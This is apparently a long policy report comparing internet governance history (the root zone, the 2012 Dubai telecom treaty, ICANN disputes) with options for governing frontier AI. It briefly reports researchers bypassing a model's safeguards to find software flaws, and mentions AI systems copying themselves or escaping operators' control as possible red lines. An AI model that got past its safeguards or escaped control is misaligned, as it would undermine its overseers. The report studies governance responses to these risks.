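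The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but by its account the Commerce Department's own testers also judged the safeguards extremely strong.

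According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter to block the technique and promised the U.S. government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The United States was the only government involved, as with the root zone contracts of 1998, and foreign governments learned about the order when their access stopped.

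Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. President Macron wanted wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed it to protect its energy, water and health systems from cyberattack. According to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", which Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes as an exemption from the ban for a limited number of partners. The leaders discussed the proposal but did not settle it. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that Macron expected progress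 within weeks.

The scheme would have been a concession to allies, but as Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out, Washington would still decide who received a model, for which uses and under what conditions. Paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda at least promised governments an equal footing, though vaguely, while a trusted partner would have only a permission that Washington could withdraw.

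Giving allies access would also divide the countries that have a reason to object. In November 2005 the American letter pulled the EU away from Brazil and the other critics. Access could have the same effect in AI, since a European government that can use Mythos has less reason to join developing countries in asking for general rules. China has noticed this opportunity. On the last day of the G7 summit, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join the cooperation body that became WAICO, and Chinese companies already offer models that anyone can download, as The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported.

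### Which conditions of 2016 are present

The most important condition is missing because frontier models are very valuable. A state that controls them gains money, military advantage and a head start in finding weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. Sharing them also carries risks that sharing the root zone did not. If Washington had regretted the 2016 transfer, the list of domains would still have been public and harmless, but a government that hands over a model's files can't get them back.

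Washington also never promised to step back from AI. It says it wants the world to adopt American technology and standards. Its tone has softened a little since Kratsios's speech. It sent an adviser to the Global Dialogue in July 2026, but the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

So far, a trusted successor exists only as a proposal. At Évian, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the United States would lead in close cooperation with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) welcomed the idea, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. The AI safety institutes have more experience, and the British one helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But testing models for one's own government is a much narrower job than deciding who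 in the world may use them.

In 2013 the technical organisations asked the American government to step back, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the G7 summit to call for an American-led coalition. Anthropic does want a transparent process, set out in law, to limit Washington.

Holding the power is increasingly harming American interests, and this is the closest parallel to 2013. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that the order showed the United States can cut off access at any time without having to disclose its reasons, and argues that using the law in this way discredits export controls as a legitimate tool. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that such orders undermine the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad, because they encourage other countries to build their own. This pressure will take time to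 have an effect. Europe is planning large computing centres, but it would probably fill them with American chips.

Legally, a handover would be as easy as it was for the root zone, since the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls without a vote in Congress. But the department could impose them again just as easily, so a handover that depends on one official's letter would not reassure anyone.

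China makes the problem harder in a way that has no parallel in the root zone dispute. It has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power and its own leading developers, so if the American government gave up control, China would still have its own. Any agreement to share power over frontier models would need both countries to take part, and each would have to believe that the other was complying.

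A demand in Geneva in June 2027 that Washington hand over its control of frontier models would therefore probably fail, as the demand that it give up control of the domain name system did in 2005. Rules on how it uses that control are a more realistic aim. Paragraph 63 of the Tunis Agenda is a useful precedent, because it protected national domains eleven years before the United States gave up its control and required it to concede almost nothing. For AI, the equivalent would be published criteria for cutting off access, advance notice except in emergencies, and protection for hospitals and power grids that already depend on a model. American companies also want predictable rules, since *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) predicts that different countries will get different versions of their products.

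Washington will object that it sometimes has to act quickly and can't reveal what it knows. An emergency exception could address this if it set a deadline for giving the affected governments reasons, in confidence if necessary. The United States gave its own officials ten working days to answer proposed changes to the root zone.

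## Choosing between a treaty and a declaration

If Washington ever agreed to criteria for cutting off access to AI models, governments would have to decide whether to put those criteria in a treaty or a declaration. Ratifying a treaty can take years, and any state can stay out. Governments can adopt a declaration within days, but it would not bind them.

Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) always chose declarations over treaties. The best-known attempt to bring the internet into a treaty was at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Dubai in December 2012. The attempt split the ITU's members into two groups, which still follow different versions of the same agreement.

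### Revising a telephone treaty

The Dubai conference met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. This treaty sets general principles for connecting networks in different countries, as ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)* explains. It also covers how telephone companies share the income from international calls. The ITU's members had last revised it in Melbourne in 1988, when state monopolies still ran most telephone systems.

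It was unclear whether anyone still needed the treaty. Milton Mueller, who had helped to brief the Tunis negotiators, argued in the Internet Governance Project's *ITU Phobia* (2012) that competition and trade agreements had made it redundant. His sources told him that European governments thought so too. But in 2008 the United States had called a revision important and necessary, and it went to Dubai hoping to sign a revised treaty.

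Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 countries attended the Dubai conference, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries*. European telephone companies wanted a "sending party pays" rule, requiring senders of traffic to pay for its delivery. Iptegrity's *WCIT-2012* describes the plan as a fast lane for those who paid and a slower one for everybody else. The final text included no part of the plan.

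Russia's proposals were more divisive. Russia wanted a new chapter on the internet, which Intellectual Property Watch's *World Conference on International Telecommunication* (2012) traces to a demand familiar from WSIS, that all governments should have an equal say over names, numbers and basic infrastructure. The Russian Federation's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2012) defined a "national Internet segment" as the networks on a state's territory that carry internet traffic, and would have given states some responsibility for the segment's integrity and security.

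The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had said several times in his opening speech that internet governance was not up for negotiation, but Russia submitted its text. After a week of fruitless informal talks, the host, the United Arab Emirates, announced a joint version. The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* (2012) names eight sponsors: Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Bahrain, Iraq and the Emirates. Their text would have let states block some internet locations and take control of address allocation.

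Touré then offered a compromise. The treaty would leave the internet out, and a separate, non-binding resolution would deal with it.

### The disputed articles

Two short articles caused much of the argument about the treaty itself. Article 6 (draft Article 5A) commits governments to "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks. Under Article 7 (draft Article 5B), they should try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", or spam. ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) contains both.

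Western delegations worried about how governments might use these articles. Spam filters often have to examine messages, so a duty to fight spam could become an excuse for censorship. A member of the British delegation linked Article 5A to an ITU standard for deep packet inspection, a technique for reading the contents of internet traffic as well as its address. Mueller quotes this argument and rejects it, because the treaty never mentions the standard and the ITU can't force anyone to use it.

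Governments also disagreed about which companies the treaty should cover. The broad term "operating agencies" might have included businesses that had little to do with public telephone services. A Panamanian proposal settled the wording by limiting the treaty to agencies that a state authorises or recognises, although Britain still thought this was inconsistent with the ITU's constitution.

The chair, Mohamed al-Ghanim of the Emirates, dropped a draft article on national management of names and addresses. He also added a sentence to exclude content, and Iran improved its wording on behalf of the Asia-Pacific countries. The version in the treaty is "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications."

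### The show of nameplates

The plenary reached the resolution on the internet after midnight on the night of 12 December. The draft invited governments to develop their positions on internet policy at ITU meetings and instructed the secretary-general to help the ITU play "an active and constructive role".

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an internet policy scholar who later joined ICANN's board, explained in CircleID's *WCIT and Internet Governance* (2012) why such mild wording caused suspicion. The resolution cited paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, on the sovereign rights of states, but not paragraph 55, which recognises that the existing arrangements work. When someone proposed adding paragraph 55, Saudi Arabia objected, and Russia threatened to bring back the eight-country text if the resolution changed.

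At nearly two in the morning, al-Ghanim asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could gauge support for the resolution. Kleinwächter estimated that 50 to 60 delegations supported it and 30 to 40 wanted to delete it. Al-Ghanim declared that the resolution would stay.

Touré had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. Ermert (2012) reported from Dubai, in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*, that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected to the procedure. The next day New Zealand asked the conference to record that it had voted against the resolution. According to an ITU transcript, Al-Ghanim replied, "What happened yesterday was not a vote".

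### The vote on access

On the evening of 13 December, al-Ghanim presented the treaty as a package and said governments had already agreed on more than 95 percent of it. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2012), a rough transcript of the session, shows how the agreement then broke down over one sentence.

The preamble already contained a promise to respect human rights. Nigeria, speaking for the African countries, asked to add a right for all member states to access international telecommunication services. The request was partly a response to American sanctions. According to the Internet Governance Project, countries such as Sudan had complained for years that sanctions could cut them off from internet services.

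The United States, Britain and Sweden answered that human rights belong to individuals, not to states. China disagreed. Botswana's delegate explained that the proposal concerned the state's ability to obtain services for its citizens, and Togo's delegate asked what the treaty was for if it did not recognise such a right. Al-Ghanim proposed putting the sentence in its own paragraph, separate from human rights, but several Western governments still objected.

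Touré advised the chair, al-Ghanim, to leave the text alone, and al-Ghanim twice tried to do so. Iran then moved to end the debate and vote. The motion passed 93 to 0, with 16 abstentions, and the African sentence passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. Al-Ghanim immediately declared the whole treaty adopted.

The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, then announced that the United States was "not able to sign the agreement in the current form". He objected to the provisions on spam and to the resolution on the internet. Britain also refused, and Sweden said it would consult its capital.

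### 89 signatures

On 14 December, 89 states signed the UN telecom treaty over US objections to possible regulation of the internet (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). Ermert counted 144 eligible delegations, so 55 did not sign. These included the United States, the EU countries and Japan, as well as Kenya, Costa Rica, Colombia and India.

Both sides could claim a majority, by different measures. Touré pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and most of those still offline. Mueller estimated that the countries refusing to sign accounted for about two-thirds of the telecommunications and internet economy.

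He also thought the Americans had turned a victory into a defeat. The word "internet" doesn't appear in the treaty's articles, and the resolution isn't binding. The ITU could not have used either to take over the internet, because it has no power to enforce its rules. Kleinwächter was more suspicious and thought the resolution might become a "Trojan Horse" for a government-led system inside the ITU. According to the Jackson Free Press, the US-led group feared that authoritarian governments would cite UN rules to justify controls at home. The treaty's wording gives them little to cite, but it also gave the United States little reason to sign.

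The revised treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that had joined it, while the others kept to the 1988 version. The Dubai conference had suggested holding such conferences periodically, for example every eight years. Instead, the ITU set up a group of experts, who could not agree whether the treaty needed another revision. In 2018 the Arab countries, with African backing, proposed a new conference but won too little support. ICANN reported that governments settled for a second expert group. That group ended in 2022 with the same disagreement.

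Before the 2025 WSIS review, a group of former Soviet states led by Russia again called for a binding framework, according to CircleID's *RCC Pushes for State-Led Internet Governance Ahead of WSIS+20 Review*. The review produced another non-binding resolution.

### Why binding internet rules stalled

People who followed these negotiations give several explanations, and other cases offer a way to test them.

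One explanation for the Dubai treaty's failure is that governments disagree too deeply about state control of online speech. This disagreement made Western governments distrust Russia and its allies, but it can't be the whole explanation. The treaty expressly excludes content, and the UN adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024 despite similar arguments about censorship and human rights.

Another explanation is that the United States, the leading power, already had what it wanted. The Tunis compromise had left it in control of the root zone, so a treaty could only have reduced its influence. There was a precedent outside the ITU in the 1970s and 1980s, when developing countries pressed UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, for a fairer international order in news and broadcasting. As Schoemaker (2026) recalls in *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues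 on AI*, the United States left the agency in 1984 and Britain in 1985. But American self-interest doesn't explain why Kenya or Costa Rica stayed out of the Dubai treaty.

Consensus rules let a single state block a text, and at WSIS they probably prevented a stronger outcome. In Dubai, the majority adopted a treaty by vote, but a vote can't make a state ratify, and the countries that mattered most to the treaty did not join.

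In the final session, member states insisted on the access clause against the advice of the ITU's own leader. The committee that India proposed in 2011 would have sat outside the ITU, and it failed as well. Even so, people also often blame the ITU. Britain's delegate named the Internet Governance Forum and ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee as better places to discuss the internet, and Mueller called the fear of the ITU a phobia.

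The last explanation is that the internet worked without a treaty. This and American satisfaction with the status quo fit the cases best. Email and telephone calls between the two groups of countries continued after Dubai. A network operator gains from using the same addresses and technical standards as everyone else, whether or not its government has signed anything. Few governments outside Russia's group needed a treaty badly enough to accept one they disliked.

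### Binding texts that governments did conclude

Governments chose a treaty for cybercrime because police often need evidence held by companies in other countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in November 2001. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to draft it. Members must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, give police the power to preserve data quickly, and run a 24-hour contact point for foreign requests. Russia objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data across borders without asking the other government, and never joined.

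In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a global alternative. The United States and the EU were on the losing side of the 79 to 60 vote, but they took part in the negotiations and shaped the result. At the last session in August 2024, Iran demanded votes on deleting human rights safeguards, much as it had forced the vote in Dubai. This time it lost, and governments adopted the text by consensus. The convention covers evidence of any crime that carries a prison sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies criticised this scope as too broad.

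The Council of Europe's convention on AI was the first binding international treaty on the subject. Countries that join it must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To reach agreement, the negotiators left national security out and let each government choose how to deal with private companies.

| Text | Concluded | Membership and status |
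|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 2001 | In force since 2004. About 80 members, including the United States, Japan and Brazil, but not Russia, China or India |
| International Telecommunication Regulations (Dubai version) | 2012 | In force since 2015. 89 states signed in Dubai |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | Signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Needs five ratifications to take effect |
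| UN cybercrime convention | 2024 | 72 signed in Hanoi in October 2025, among them the EU, China and Russia, but not the United States. Needs 40 ratifications to take effect |

The two cybercrime treaties give governments something they can only get from each other. The AI convention gives them much less of this and mostly commits them to regulate themselves. It was easier to conclude because it leaves them so much discretion.

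### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A signed treaty may have no effect. The largest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 with stronger methods. The treaties concerned trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, shipping and security.

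Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. In the pooled results, treaties in other areas mostly had no effect, or even an undesirable one. Among the design choices that negotiators control, such as reporting duties, complaint procedures and enforcement, only enforcement had the potential to make these other treaties more effective. The treaties that worked seemed to do so mainly by changing what governments and officials considered normal, and less through later legal proceedings.

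Nobody can assign treaties to countries at random, so these studies have to estimate what would have happened without the treaties. Governments often ratify what they already intended to do, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. They also write treaties about problems that are getting worse, which makes treaties look less effective. Researchers have studied only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

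The review compared having a treaty with having none, so it can't show whether a declaration would have worked better. If changing norms matters most, a declaration that ministers negotiate seriously might achieve some of the same effect more easily. The finding on enforcement matters more for a text that asks states to give up something valuable. The Montreal Protocol, for example, bars its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a country that stayed outside would lose customers.

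None of the three conventions on cybercrime and AI has a comparable penalty.

### Proposals for an AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and drafted recommendations of their own. Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for stronger action on extreme AI risks. Their conditional AI safety treaty would work in this order:

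1. Governments agree a threshold for computing power, measured by the number of calculations used to train a model.
2. Any developer that wants to exceed the threshold submits to audits of the model, of its security against theft and of the company's management.
3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. The network can order a pause if it finds the risks unacceptable.

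A threshold on training computation is attractive because large computing centres are hard to hide and only a few companies make the chips. But proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about 300 times the lowest figure. Better methods also let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so the threshold would need frequent revision, which some researchers suggest should happen every couple of months. Governments can't renegotiate a treaty that often, so they would have to let a technical body set the number.

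A more basic weakness of the audits is that a good result would prove little about a model's safety. The British institute has stated that its tests can't certify a model as safe. An institute could still order a pause when a test reveals a danger.

Enforcement is the hardest part, because the American government would have to let an international network stop an American company. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by Trager and others that comes closer to what Hoffman's team found effective. An international organisation would certify whether each country meets agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. That might pressure a small country, but the United States and China could probably ignore the scheme unless they joined it together.

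Some lawyers prefer a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and adds detailed protocols later. The best-known example is the 1992 UN climate convention. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a treaty on AI could be too broad, and recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them. The history of "enhanced cooperation" supports their advice.

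The nuclear record suggests when a leading power might accept limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, an AI treaty has to wait until the United States and China both feel vulnerable.

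The risks of AI are less visible than a nuclear explosion, and the two governments may not recognise a shared danger at the same time. But Washington has restricted its own companies' models because of what they could do to computer systems, which suggests it takes at least one danger seriously.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

Other campaigners want governments to start with a short list of prohibitions. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, now one of the chairs of the UN Scientific Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its examples of possible red lines included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human permission.

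Governments can agree on a ban without first agreeing how to measure risk in general, which is an advantage over the conditional treaty. They may also give up little if nobody yet wants to do what the ban forbids. But somebody has to be able to detect violations, and whether a human or a machine controls a missile may depend on software that no inspector will ever see.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in July 2026 that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Governments and companies have put more effort into technical standards. The ITU adopted one for testing AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy leads the work to implement it. Standards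 are voluntary, but a government can make one compulsory without a treaty by citing it in a law or a purchasing contract. If other countries leave this work to China, Chinese tests may define what counts as a safe model.

### What WAICO's members signed

WAICO, by contrast, has a founding agreement. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States did not sign it.

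An agreement that founds an organisation mainly commits its members to accept its rules and purposes, and usually to share its costs. Nothing China announced before the signing would have limited what members can build or required anyone to inspect a model.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plans for WAICO with fourteen other AI governance bodies and texts. They scored each by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, level with a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the EU's AI Act scored lowest at −2. WAICO was the only proposed organisation that would admit any state, apply no test of political values, and build its agenda around development.

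A month before the signing, WAICO was also among the least developed, scoring one on a five-point scale for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. Most of the researchers who scored it work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they relied on statements by WAICO's founders, so the scores reflect what the founders intended. China's plan does list safety and controllability among its principles.

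WAICO therefore shows that a text can be binding without restricting AI. The organisation might still matter for safety later, because a standing body can adopt rules that a summit can't. But members who joined for help with development would have to agree to those rules, which would not apply to the American companies that make many of the leading models.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have used the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Decisions there require consensus, so any military power can block them. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text.

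The governments did not decide whether that text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Leaving the question open got the work started. Unlike "enhanced cooperation", the mandate specifies who has to produce what, and by when. If the experts write precise rules, governments can argue about the legal force of an actual text.

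Supporters of a treaty could also leave the consensus forum, as the opponents of anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. They got a ban in 1997 that most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. The ban still reduced the use and production of mines by many other countries. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be weakened more if such countries stayed out, because the states with the most advanced systems would be free of any new rules.

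### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed another text, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

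Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), which suggests a declaration rather than a treaty. This order carries a risk, because a government without its own law on incident reports has no example of its own to show others and is asking them to promise something it doesn't yet require at home.

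Unlike WAICO and the G7, the G20 includes both the United States and China. In September 2026 its innovation ministers, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. The statement covered innovation, skills, intellectual property, standards and investment, according to the Washington Examiner. Independent checks on frontier models will be harder to agree on than these subjects, and Britain may have to choose between keeping every member's support and keeping the checks in the text.

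### A narrow treaty beside a broad declaration

Hosts don't have to put everything in one text. The convention that followed the Chernobyl accident is a useful model. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and neighbouring countries learned of it late. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border, and it came into force the next month. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed. The convention left reactor design to each country and required states to share only information that every government wanted from the others.

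An AI equivalent could require governments to warn each other when someone steals a dangerous model, or when a system escapes its operators' control and could cause harm abroad. The United States and China would each want these warnings about the other's models but would fear revealing their own weaknesses, so the duty would need a clear definition of an incident and a confidential channel. Given what Hoffman's team found, a penalty would also help. States that fail to report could lose access to the others' warnings and test results.

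Governments could put prosperity, access and ethics in a declaration, where disagreements about wording do less damage. They could not finish even a short treaty during two days in Geneva in June 2027, and the Swiss government already opposes a parliamentary motion to start work there on an agreement covering all severe AI risks. A mandate limited to incident warnings would be much less ambitious. It should name the organisation that will host the talks and set a date for the first draft.

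## Settling disputes inside a technical body: the record of ICANN

A duty to report AI incidents would soon lead to arguments about who had failed to report what. The WSIS texts created no way to settle such arguments. ICANN has had a dispute process for most of its existence, and companies and governments have tested it in several long disputes.

### How ICANN makes a decision

ICANN's powers are narrow. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), it may not regulate what people publish, and it holds no regulatory authority from any government. A policy on generic domains, such as .com, goes through these steps:

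1. A council of the people affected develops the policy. Its members include companies that run domains, companies that sell names, other businesses and non-commercial users.
2. ICANN publishes the proposal at least 21 days before the board acts, and anyone may comment.
3. If the proposal affects public policy, ICANN asks the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) for its opinion.
4. The board votes, and publishes its reasons and each director's vote. If the council backed the policy by a large majority, the board needs more than two-thirds of its votes to refuse it.
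5. ICANN applies the policy through its contracts.

The board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, ICANN's constituencies pick seven, and the president holds the last seat. No government official may be a director, and no region may have more than five directors besides the president.

Governments have more influence than their advisory role implies. If the GAC adopts advice without a formal objection from any member, the board needs at least 60 percent of its votes to reject it, according to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*. The board must then look for a solution with the committee. If they find none, the board can still reject the advice but must explain why.

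ICANN can give orders only to companies that have signed a contract with it. These companies agree to follow its policies and pay its fees. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its domain or its right to sell names. Most national domains, such as .fr, are outside this system.

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask the board to reconsider, and the board must answer within 135 days. They can also request an independent review. Each side chooses one arbitrator, those two choose a third, and the panel decides whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws. It does not decide who should get a domain. Claims about national domains and IP addresses are excluded.

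### .xxx: governments object late

ICM Registry, led by the British entrepreneur Stuart Lawley, wanted to run .xxx as a voluntary domain for pornography. It argued that the label would make such sites easier to filter. ICANN rejected its first application in 2000 and invited new applications in 2003 for "sponsored" domains, each of which had to serve a clearly defined community.

ICM applied again in March 2004. ICANN's expert evaluators concluded that pornography websites were not such a community, but the board gave ICM another chance. In April 2005 the chair of the GAC told ICANN that no member had expressed reservations about any of the applications. On 1 June the board voted 6 to 3 to negotiate a contract.

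Governments started to object the next month. The American delegate told the others that they had already had several chances to raise the matter. On 11 August, the US Commerce Department asked for a delay, citing nearly 6,000 letters and emails. Vint Cerf, ICANN's chairman, said of the dilemma, "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't." If ICANN dropped .xxx, it would appear to be taking orders from Washington three months before the Tunis summit.

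The board repeatedly asked for changes to the contract, and in March 2007 it rejected the application by 9 votes to 5. It said that ICM had no clearly defined community behind it and that ICANN might end up policing content. Susan Crawford, a director who voted against the rejection, called the resolution "unprincipled" and said governments should not be able to veto what ICANN does.

ICM then became the first company to use independent review. The panel, which included Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, ruled by 2 to 1 in February 2010 that the board had accepted ICM's community in June 2005 and had broken its own rules by reopening the question. In the ruling, which ICANN (2016) later filed in full as evidence in another case, the panel accepted the directors' word that they had not voted under government pressure, but said it could not tell how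 much that pressure had mattered. It also held that its ruling was only advisory. Dickran Tevrizian, the dissenting arbitrator, feared that any disgruntled person or government could now second-guess ICANN.

The board could have ignored the ruling, but ICANN (2010) accepted the main findings that June. According to GAC's *2011-03-18-ICM-1* (2011), there was still no member government that actively supported the domain, and some were "emphatically opposed". The committee also warned that some governments might block it, which could threaten the principle that every address works everywhere.

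The board approved .xxx on 18 March 2011, with 9 votes for, 3 against and 4 abstentions. The Internet Governance Project's *Why ICANN's approval of the .XXX domain is an important precedent* (2011) praised the directors for pointing out that governments had never advised against the domain. Where the contract conflicted with earlier advice, ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that a formal consultation failed and the board then published its reasons. The Commerce Department let the domain into the root zone in April, although it had helped delay it in 2005.

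Had the governments agreed on clear advice against .xxx, nine votes would not be enough under today's 60 percent rule.

### .africa: a win on procedure

Two organisations applied for .africa in ICANN's 2012 round of new domains. One was DotConnectAfrica, a non-profit registered in Mauritius and led by Sophia Bekele, who had campaigned for the domain for years. The other was ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit supported by the African Union Commission. The rules required applicants for a continent's name to have the support of at least 60 percent of that continent's governments.

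The African Union Commission joined the GAC and opposed DotConnectAfrica's application there. In April 2013 the committee advised against the application by consensus and gave no reasons. ICANN accepted the advice two months later and stopped evaluating the application. DotConnectAfrica asked for an independent review. ICANN signed a contract with DotConnectAfrica's rival in March 2014, while the case was still open, and the review panel had to tell ICANN to wait.

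In July 2015 the panel ruled for DotConnectAfrica. It held that the board should have investigated before acting on unexplained advice. Unlike the .xxx panel, it considered its rulings binding, and it told ICANN to resume the evaluation where it had stopped.

DotConnectAfrica then failed that evaluation because it could not show enough government support. It relied partly on a 2009 letter from the African Union Commission, which withdrew its support in 2010. ICANN gave .africa to ZA Central Registry, and the domain went live in February 2017.

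DotConnectAfrica had sued ICANN in California in 2016, but ICANN's application form made every applicant give up the right to go to court. DotConnectAfrica had earlier argued to the panel that, because of this waiver, it had no other forum and needed a strong review. In 2019 a judge ruled that it could not take the opposite position in court. An appeal court agreed in 2021, so no court ever tried its accusations against ICANN's staff.

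### .amazon: eight countries against a company

The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon in the same 2012 round. Brazil and Peru objected that the name was part of the heritage of the region and its peoples, and that a private owner could stop others from using it to protect the rainforest. Amazon replied that it held trademarks around the world, including in both countries, and that no law gave a government exclusive rights to the word.

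The United States at first prevented consensus against the .amazon application in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). After it stood aside in July 2013, the committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it in May 2014.

Amazon won its review in July 2017, with one arbitrator dissenting in part. The panel held that the board had to judge for itself whether there were sound public policy reasons for refusal, rather than simply defer to governments. It also held that the GAC should have let the company put its case in writing. The panel told the board to reconsider.

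ICANN then spent almost two years trying to arrange a deal between Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. The company offered Kindle e-readers and web hosting, among other things. The countries wanted a share in running the domain and never agreed. In May 2019 the board decided to go ahead without them. It rejected Colombia's request to reconsider, and .amazon went live in May 2020.

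The countries' objection delayed the domain for years but did not stop it. Still, Amazon's contract lets each country use one name under the domain and obliges the company to block up to 1,500 names that matter to the region's culture. ICANN can enforce these terms, which it could not have done with a promise from Amazon alone.

### The reforms of 2016

When the US government still approved changes to the root zone, many people assumed that it could also discipline ICANN. ICANN (2016) gives the loss of this "perceived enforcement body" as the reason for the new arrangements that took effect when the American role ended.

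The main one is the Empowered Community, an association under Californian law with five members: ICANN's councils for addresses, country domains and generic domains, its committee for ordinary internet users, and the GAC. The community can:

- remove individual directors, or the whole board except the president;
- reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws;
- veto changes to the most important bylaws, which need its approval;
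- start an independent review, or sue ICANN in court.

Before taking office, directors sign a resignation letter that takes effect if the community removes them. Recalling the whole board requires the support of four of the community's five members, with no more than one objecting.

The reformers also limited what governments could do with their new vote. If the board acts on the GAC's consensus advice and the rest of the community challenges the decision, the GAC can't vote on the challenge. In return, governments got the 60 percent rule, which replaced a simple majority. DotConnectAfrica, which had already lost an application to GAC advice, opposed an earlier proposal to require two-thirds, according to CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Not to Adopt Proposed Amendment* (2014).

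Independent review rulings are now final and enforceable in court, and panels can examine staff actions as well as board decisions. ICANN pays for the panel, though each side usually pays its own lawyers.

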